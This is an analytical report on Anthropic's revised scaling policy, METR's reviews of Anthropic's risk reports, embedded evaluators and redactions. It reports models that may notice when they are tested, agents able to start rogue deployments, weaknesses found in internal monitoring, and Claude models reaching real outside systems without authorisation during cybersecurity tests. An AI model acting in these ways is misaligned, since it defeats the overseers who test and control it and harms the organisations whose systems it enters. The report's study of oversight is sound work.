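Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. In all other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

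Unlike the old promise, this leaves out a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. In the terms Judge-Lord and colleagues used for timber, the rule on pausing has become much less prescriptive, while the risk reports have widened the policy's scope.

Anthropic had loosened its testing rules earlier, partly in response to its own lapses. After the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility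 and better tracking. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

A three-day delay is trivial, and rushed tests may be worse than late ones. But Anthropic could change the requirement it had missed, whereas a timber company in the FSC would have had to persuade the other chambers to change one.

The change on insiders came at a more awkward time, as Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first declared that standard in force for a model. Until then the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard was meant to achieve, and that stopping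 sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but Anthropic still settled what the standard meant only when it was about to apply it.

### The drafter's case for version 3

Karnofsky argues that the promise to pause made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to stop or slow down unilaterally, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for automating research. It admitted that crossing this threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

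Karnofsky also thinks the higher targets were out of reach. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers once the models reached capabilities that its leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came.

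Karnofsky contrasts this with the goal of making it hard to trick models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable, and it required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He had a leading role in the policy, so he is not neutral, but his admission that other parts failed makes his claim more credible.

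Karnofsky also points to the lack of clear evidence about risk. METR assumed in its 2023 proposal that tests would reveal when a model became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would appear to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on.

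### What the objections get right

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, described the old policy as central to Anthropic's safety effort. She understood it to mean that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't control its tools or ensure they were safe, it "would stop building them". Karnofsky says the company always reserved the right to change the policy if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

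Karnofsky also responds to the worry that Anthropic is starting a race to the bottom. He replies that no leading company would have paused for long on its own, so it is better to admit this early. Regulators might conclude that companies' safety promises are empty, but they might also conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both are largely true. Staff at Anthropic have questioned whether new public goals will motivate people as well as the threat of a pause did. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough, but calls this an open question.

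His argument about honesty seems to describe the problem correctly, since a company that assesses its own models has a reason to be generous. It is less convincing as a reason to remove the consequence, because Anthropic could instead have let outsiders make the final decision on whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3 moves some way towards this with outside reviews, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

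The argument about competitors is stronger, and METR had accepted a version of it from the start. Its 2023 proposal let a company continue if others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.4 retains part of this. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks. If the overall danger is high and it cites competitors to justify going ahead, it must describe what it did to alert the public and seek regulation.

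The main difference is that under METR's design, a company without adequate protections would pause unless it publicly invoked an exception, whereas under version 3.4 it can continue unless one of the two situations applies. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, invoking the exception would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that companies drop such promises once they become inconvenient. He may be right, but Anthropic never tried it, so nobody knows how governments would have reacted to a leading AI company declaring its own work unsafe.

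METR does not seem to have published a formal response to the rewrite. Its *Updates* lists no post about it, and the next entries on Anthropic, in March 2026, are a review of a report on the risk of sabotage and a test of the company's internal monitoring. METR's staff may have commented elsewhere or advised Anthropic privately.

### Easier goals, and a pause anyway

Version 3 replaced many of the old requirements with a public list of safety goals, against which Anthropic grades itself. In February 2026, for example, the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported that it had finished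 on 6 October.

Karnofsky compares the new goals to a runner trying for a personal best instead of a world record. Finishing nearly three months early could mean the goal was motivating or that it was too easy. Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success, which is some evidence that the goal wasn't trivial. But Anthropic chose the goal, measured the result and declared success, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

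The new rule on pausing soon became relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

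According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down after crossing the corresponding threshold, unless it had met security targets he considered unachievable. Version 3.4 did not automatically require this. OpenAI and Google had models of similar strength, so Anthropic was not obviously in the lead, and it would have been hard to show that every serious competitor had its risks under control.

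Yet on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes principles for AI legislation. The pause is much narrower than a pause on development, because Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them internally. But it does restrict the company, and Anthropic seems to have adopted it voluntarily.

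A researcher who scored only the policy's text would have missed this. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a company can be more willing to act when it isn't bound by a commitment. The drawback is that Anthropic can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it did so too soon. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is also preparing a policy framework on how fast AI research should go, which might eventually provide such a standard.

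### Do companies with outside advisers score higher?

If advice makes frameworks stricter, companies that took more of it should have stricter frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, gives the most detailed ratings. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

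Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Abu Dhabi-based AI company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by matching commitments their competitors had already made.

ARC Evals advised Anthropic, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. These two companies averaged 29%, while the other ten averaged about 17%. Two companies picked at random from the twelve would have only a one in 22 chance of both being in the top three.

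This comparison is fragile support for the strictness claim, because SaferAI scored a framework it had helped to write, and excluding G42 leaves only one company. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasoning for every score so that others can check it. But even if the scoring was fair, an organisation that advises a company will recommend what it thinks is important, and will later look for the same things when it scores that company.

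It is also hard to say which companies had advisers. METR made recommendations on experiments that OpenAI ran under its framework in 2025, and OpenAI followed up on them, but advice on tests isn't the same as advice on the policy. Other companies may have taken advice without disclosing it. If Naver (10%) and Cohere had done so, the advised and unadvised companies would both average 19%.

Finally, a company that worries about catastrophic risk is more likely both to ask for help and to write a strict policy. Studies of certification face the same selection problem, but researchers could compare thousands of forests before and after certification. For AI frameworks, they have twelve companies, most with no earlier framework to compare.

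The scores also measure only what companies promise, not whether the promises are well designed or kept, so a company could score well with a clearly defined threshold that is far too high. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. Under their method, version 3 would probably lose points for weakening the promise to pause and gain points for adding outside review, but it isn't clear which change would affect the score more.

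Companies evidently adopted much of the format METR proposed, but few adopted the firm commitments that were supposed to go with it. In 2023 METR asked companies to specify limits, a response and means of accountability. Two years later, every company in the ranking scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing. METR's own comparison, updated in December 2025, describes the elements the policies share but doesn't score them.

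### A king's principles and a ballot measure

The Dumfries House Principles on AI came from a very different kind of adviser, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders. After King Charles brought AI leaders together at a Scottish country house in September 2026, the foundation ran confidential talks that led to ten principles, published on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people helped develop them, along with academics, officials and civil society.

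LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the foundation drafted the text, which would make it more clearly a co-author than METR was in 2023. Citing the BBC, LaCasse also calls several of the companies signatories, whereas the foundation describes them only as contributors. The difference matters because a company that has signed can at least be accused of breaking a commitment.

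The principles are much broader than Anthropic's policy, covering work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of benefits as well as safety. But they contain few requirements that anyone could check. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the requirement that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which comes with no test or threshold that an evaluator could use to decide whether a company should delay a model. The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, so the lack of tests isn't a failure by its own standards. The principles might still influence later laws, but it is far too early to tell.

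The American government obtained narrower commitments that are easier to check. LaCasse reports that leading developers agreed to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by the end of January. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed these dates, but the failure would be public.

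Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews films, games and apps for parents, had more bargaining power. It had worked with OpenAI on guidance for families, and in January 2026 the two combined their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. The charity could have put its own version to the voters, so OpenAI had a reason to compromise, much as in Baron's theory of companies facing an outside threat. OpenAI also had less reason to fear being undercut by competitors, because a law would bind them too.

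The joint ballot measure dealt with children's safety rather than catastrophic risk, and it was not a company framework. But each side had written its own proposal first, so researchers can compare both with the joint version and see what each side gave up, which they can't do with METR's advice to Anthropic.

### What would the companies have written alone?

Some evidence suggests Anthropic's first policy was stricter than it would have been without outside advice. Karnofsky says he and METR based their proposed commitments on what would keep risk low, not on what a company could manage. He assumed the companies would know what was achievable and push back on the rest. Anthropic ended up with requirements that he later considered unworkable. A company writing alone would probably have started with what it could do, as Anthropic did with its new safety goals in 2026.

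But Anthropic was already unusually concerned about catastrophic risk, and its staff could have come up with a similar plan. It adopted its policy a week before METR published the general idea. METR may have persuaded Anthropic in earlier talks, or the company may already have wanted such a policy.

Other companies roughly show what happens with less pressure or interest. Stelling and colleagues note that six of the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework had not done so. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft, then removed them from the final version. These cases suggest that companies don't write strict policies automatically. However, the cases don't isolate the effect of advice, because the companies also differed in size, home government and how seriously they took the risks.

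Governments make the comparison harder still. Because of the Seoul promise, some of the twelve frameworks would probably exist even if METR had never suggested the idea. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones, so a framework could become weaker even as its advisers became more persuasive.

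METR may have had more influence through the law than through any one company's policy. In 2023 it hoped that voluntary policies would be practice for regulation, and GovAI says that the frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky observes that lawmakers have mostly required companies to have such a policy, and have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

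The most direct way to measure METR's effect on Anthropic's first policy would be to compare the adopted version with any draft written before Anthropic consulted METR. Neither organisation appears to have published such a draft.

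## Has helping to shape the frameworks softened later scrutiny of AI companies?

METR advised Anthropic mostly in private in 2023, but it has published its later judgements of the company. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk five times and agreed with the overall conclusion each time, though it often found serious faults in the reasoning.

### What METR depends on

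METR would not lose any income by criticising Anthropic. It lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses large numbers of free tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models), so a company that cut METR off would raise its costs and end its access to the company's models.

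METR's personal ties to the companies are closer than its financial ones. Its policy is to reduce the resulting conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account, but it doesn't make it easier for METR's staff to criticise friends at the companies.

A self-review problem would be more likely to show in METR's opinion of Anthropic's policy than in its reviews of the risk reports, but METR doesn't seem to have published its opinion of version 3 of the policy. The public therefore has METR's detailed opinion of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe, but not of whether the policy is still strict enough.

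### Five reviews, five agreements

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's main criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Tests might miss some misaligned reasoning | Anthropic had already fixed many problems before publication |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The model may notice when it is in a test | Anthropic prepared a revised report |
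| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | The evidence did not support the conclusion | METR still found the revised version inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment | METR made small changes to its own wording |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Models may already have crossed an early warning threshold | Anthropic told investors it had met its automated-research threshold |

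The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a report in which Anthropic described nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine. It classed its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably change the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version had 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had improved the report.

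The criticism therefore worked, but it also made METR look milder than it had been. A reader who counted only the published objections would have missed about half of the total, although METR disclosed the earlier numbers in a footnote. In March, METR (2026) handled this better by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original report and the revised version, and recommending that readers use the review of the original.

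METR's main worry in March was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

The May review was harsher. METR objected to the faults in the staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic planned some corrections, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the corrected version, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

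By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October Jurkovic and colleagues at METR guessed that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude, a criticism they could make only because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

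The fact that METR has never disagreed with the conclusion is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed all five times if the risk really was low each time. As an invented example, suppose a captured reviewer always agrees with the company, while an honest one agrees 90% of the time. The probability that an honest reviewer would agree five times running is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. After five agreements, someone who started with a 50% estimate of capture should raise it to about 63%. Now suppose that half of honest reviewers, but only a tenth of captured ones, would publish something like the May review. The estimate then falls to about 25%.

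The numbers are made up, but the harsh review should count for more than the five agreements as long as a captured reviewer would be unlikely to write it. A clever captured reviewer might criticise the reasoning loudly to make the agreement more convincing. The May review seems an odd way to do that, since it gave Anthropic's critics a reason to distrust the report.

### Criticisms METR left out

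The best evidence that working with companies has softened METR's criticism comes from METR itself. In early 2026 it examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

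The companies could not veto the report, but any company could withdraw silently before approving METR's use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned such redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them.

METR said that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

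One reader commented that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. That slightly overstates what METR admitted, because a careful researcher would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. But METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how relationships had affected its work, so the relationships presumably influenced some borderline cases. One would expect roughly this from a group that values its access, with important findings published and some minor ones left out. METR stood by its conclusions and disclosed the omissions voluntarily.

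The decision to avoid comparisons probably matters more. The fairest test of whether METR is lenient toward Anthropic would be to compare how it judges the same failing at Anthropic and at a company it never advised. Readers can't do that with a report that avoids comparing companies, and the omission also spares the worst of the four companies some embarrassment.

METR's tests of the companies' internal monitoring systems offer a rough substitute. In March a METR employee published the results of a three-week search for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to METR, the testers found several previously unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number at OpenAI. METR was evidently willing to publish embarrassing findings about the company it had advised. But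 the systems were different, and METR also has a working relationship with OpenAI, so this is only weak evidence that it treats the two companies equally.

### Working inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. They used to test a nearly finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

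Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. The company gives them equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes the results and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive information. This is a clear improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

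Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

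On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the material it needs for a particular assessment, rather than the general access an employee has. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It can set its own priorities within that run, but can examine only what the agreed access covers.

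Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

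Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of its chief executive's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work could still make the models safer, but it gives the public less information than an independent report would.

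Deeper access had already proved useful at Anthropic. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it.

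Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it might have missed it or found it later if it hadn't been preparing to show the transcripts to someone else.

### Who decides what the public sees?

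Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

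One of these people said that the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR as an organisation now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently did not adopt a complete ban, though they may restrict individual evaluators. A complete ban would have made each evaluator more dependent on a single company and made it harder to compare companies' practices.

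The companies do have secrets worth protecting. But as another person told Reuters, the same facts can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the risk. For example, a method that makes AI research much faster would help a competitor, and somebody judging whether AI progress was getting out of control would also need to know about it.

That problem arose three weeks later. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, METR had spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted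 "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A year earlier, Anthropic had made only small redactions to its pilot report, which METR thought were reasonable. METR knows more because of its closer access, but on this subject the public now has to rely more on METR's word.

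Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be good, since helping every developer speed up could make the world less safe. The reason is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and readers can't see the evidence they would need to judge which consideration mattered more.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the report was commercially sensitive and that sharing it risked accelerating other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could share the report in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. His proposal answers the objection about competitors, unless Anthropic doubts that the committee would keep the report confidential.

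The public can learn something from an evaluator's access even when it can't see the evidence. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

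Both versions of the report may have been accurate, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's test for its automated-research threshold includes a doubling of the normal pace. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below that threshold, when the private version showed that it was almost there.

### The case against METR

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison so misleading that it looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, whereas METR's staff would work alongside their own friends, or their boss's friends, at a company that could ask them to leave.

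Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses companies' money but accepts tokens that Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars.

The rest of the financial argument concerns Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. It also funded a programme at RAND, an American research institute, which recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

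The funding argument seems the weakest part of this. Even if Coefficient intended the money for METR, $10 million is only about a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August, so METR could probably afford to lose it. The donors' stake in Anthropic gives them a financial interest in its success, but they may also want to know if the company is about to cause a catastrophe.

The objection about staffing is stronger, though AI has weakened it. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had picked out of the 481 million. A few evaluators with similar tools could cover a lot of material, but they would still need to check that the tools worked, and relying on Claude to investigate itself would be awkward.

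METR has also said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or meaningfully oversee them. This is a good defence of METR, but it supports Gyges's complaint about Amodei's comparison. Since METR disclaims the role of auditor, it shouldn't leave the public thinking that somebody is supervising Anthropic the way a regulator supervises a bank.

Cotra gives the best reply to the worry about friendship. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are competent and tough. Companies would then find it much harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Readers of the May review can see that a missing answer is not the same as a "no" without trusting METR's staff. But this reply doesn't work for the November assessment, because readers have to trust METR about most of the evidence that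 mattered.

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and nobody seems to have a good answer to that objection. The new terms protect what METR publishes while it has access, but they don't guarantee that access. METR also has its own reputation and funders, so expelling it after a bad review would do Anthropic some harm, though nobody knows how much.

### Raters who didn't advise the companies

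If advising Anthropic had made METR lenient, one might expect organisations with no such history to be much harsher. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, graded seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic's framework first, out of twelve, but gave it only 34%.

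These ratings somewhat resemble METR's reviews in mixing approval with criticism. The outside raters thought Anthropic was better than its competitors but nowhere near good enough, while METR thought the risk was low but that Anthropic hadn't properly shown this. But the raters and METR were answering different questions. A company could have poor plans for controlling extremely powerful AI and still pose little danger today because its models aren't powerful enough. METR concluded something close to this in October.

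The clearest difference is that the outside raters compared companies and METR avoided doing so. A ranking gives a company a reason to catch up with its rivals, and a journalist can report it in one sentence. But the raters work mostly from what companies disclose, so they couldn't have found out that the private version of Anthropic's report was less confident than the public one.

A much better comparison would use two reviews of the same risk report, one by METR and one by an organisation that had never advised Anthropic. Both would have the same access and reach their conclusions before reading the other's. If METR was consistently less critical, especially of ideas it had helped to develop, that would be good evidence of softening.

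### From criticism to decisions

METR's criticism has improved Anthropic's documents and helped uncover an incident. Cases where it changed what Anthropic did with a model are harder to find, partly because of timing. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for over a month when METR published its March review. The August report described the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR's reviews of it came out in October and November. METR tests some models before release, but none of its five reviews seems to have delayed a release.

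Anthropic's own safeguards haven't strengthened the reviews either. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when that report came out.

The events of November come closest to showing that METR affected a decision. On 5 November METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later the company told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, and by the end of the month it had paused the general release of new advanced models. METR's findings may have contributed to both steps. But the statement to investors concerned future models, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, before METR finished its assessment. White's letter calls METR's findings serious but attributes the company's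 steps to the speed of AI progress and Amodei's principles.

The public record gives fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not silenced METR. It also includes some evidence, from METR itself, that METR's relationships with companies affect what it leaves out. The record doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too risky and Anthropic wanted to release it anyway. METR could publish its conclusion, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model.

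## Which arrangements keep both influence and independence, and would they work for AI?

An evaluator such as METR can learn little about an AI company without its cooperation, which the company can withdraw. Other industries have tried several ways to let outside experts work closely with companies without depending on the companies' goodwill. Most of these arrangements were designed for factories, forests or financial firms, and some suit AI much better than others.

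### How AI differs from timber and fish

Certification schemes deal with hundreds or thousands of producers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of its possible work, so evaluators depend more on each company than forest auditors do on each producer. But the small number also makes agreements easier, because a few signatures would cover most of the industry and everyone would see who had refused to sign.

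Shoppers don't choose chatbots by a safety label, so an NGO can't offer an AI company the commercial benefit that the FSC offers a forest owner. This weakens NGOs' influence, but it also means that no AI standard-setter depends on label fees for income, as the MSC does. Large buyers could partly replace shoppers as a source of pressure on AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence.

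AI rules also need more frequent revision. A forest changes little between annual audits, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Constant revision favours advisers who stay involved, but they then have more access to lose if they criticise the company.

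Safety frameworks are meant to prevent rare and extreme harms, so a bad evaluator may go undetected for years. Suppose a careless evaluator approves models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the evaluator's record would then look as good as a careful one's. Reputation is therefore a weak safeguard, and rules that protect independence matter more for AI evaluators than for forest auditors.

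Expertise is scarce, so disqualifying people for having advised a company would exclude some who are hard to replace. Growing legal duties mostly help independence, because a company that must have an evaluator can't dismiss its evaluators without replacing them, though it may still be able to choose friendlier ones.

### Separating the adviser from the evaluator

The simplest way to keep an organisation from reviewing its own work is to have one organisation help with the policy and another judge the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that AI evaluators sell no advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule modelled on those for financial auditors.

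That rule would not affect METR, which takes no money from AI companies. To stop advisers from reviewing their own work, a rule would also have to cover free advice and specify how long an adviser must wait before evaluating the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A two-year wait for organisations would barely have affected METR either if its advice ended when Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, because METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report came out in October 2025.

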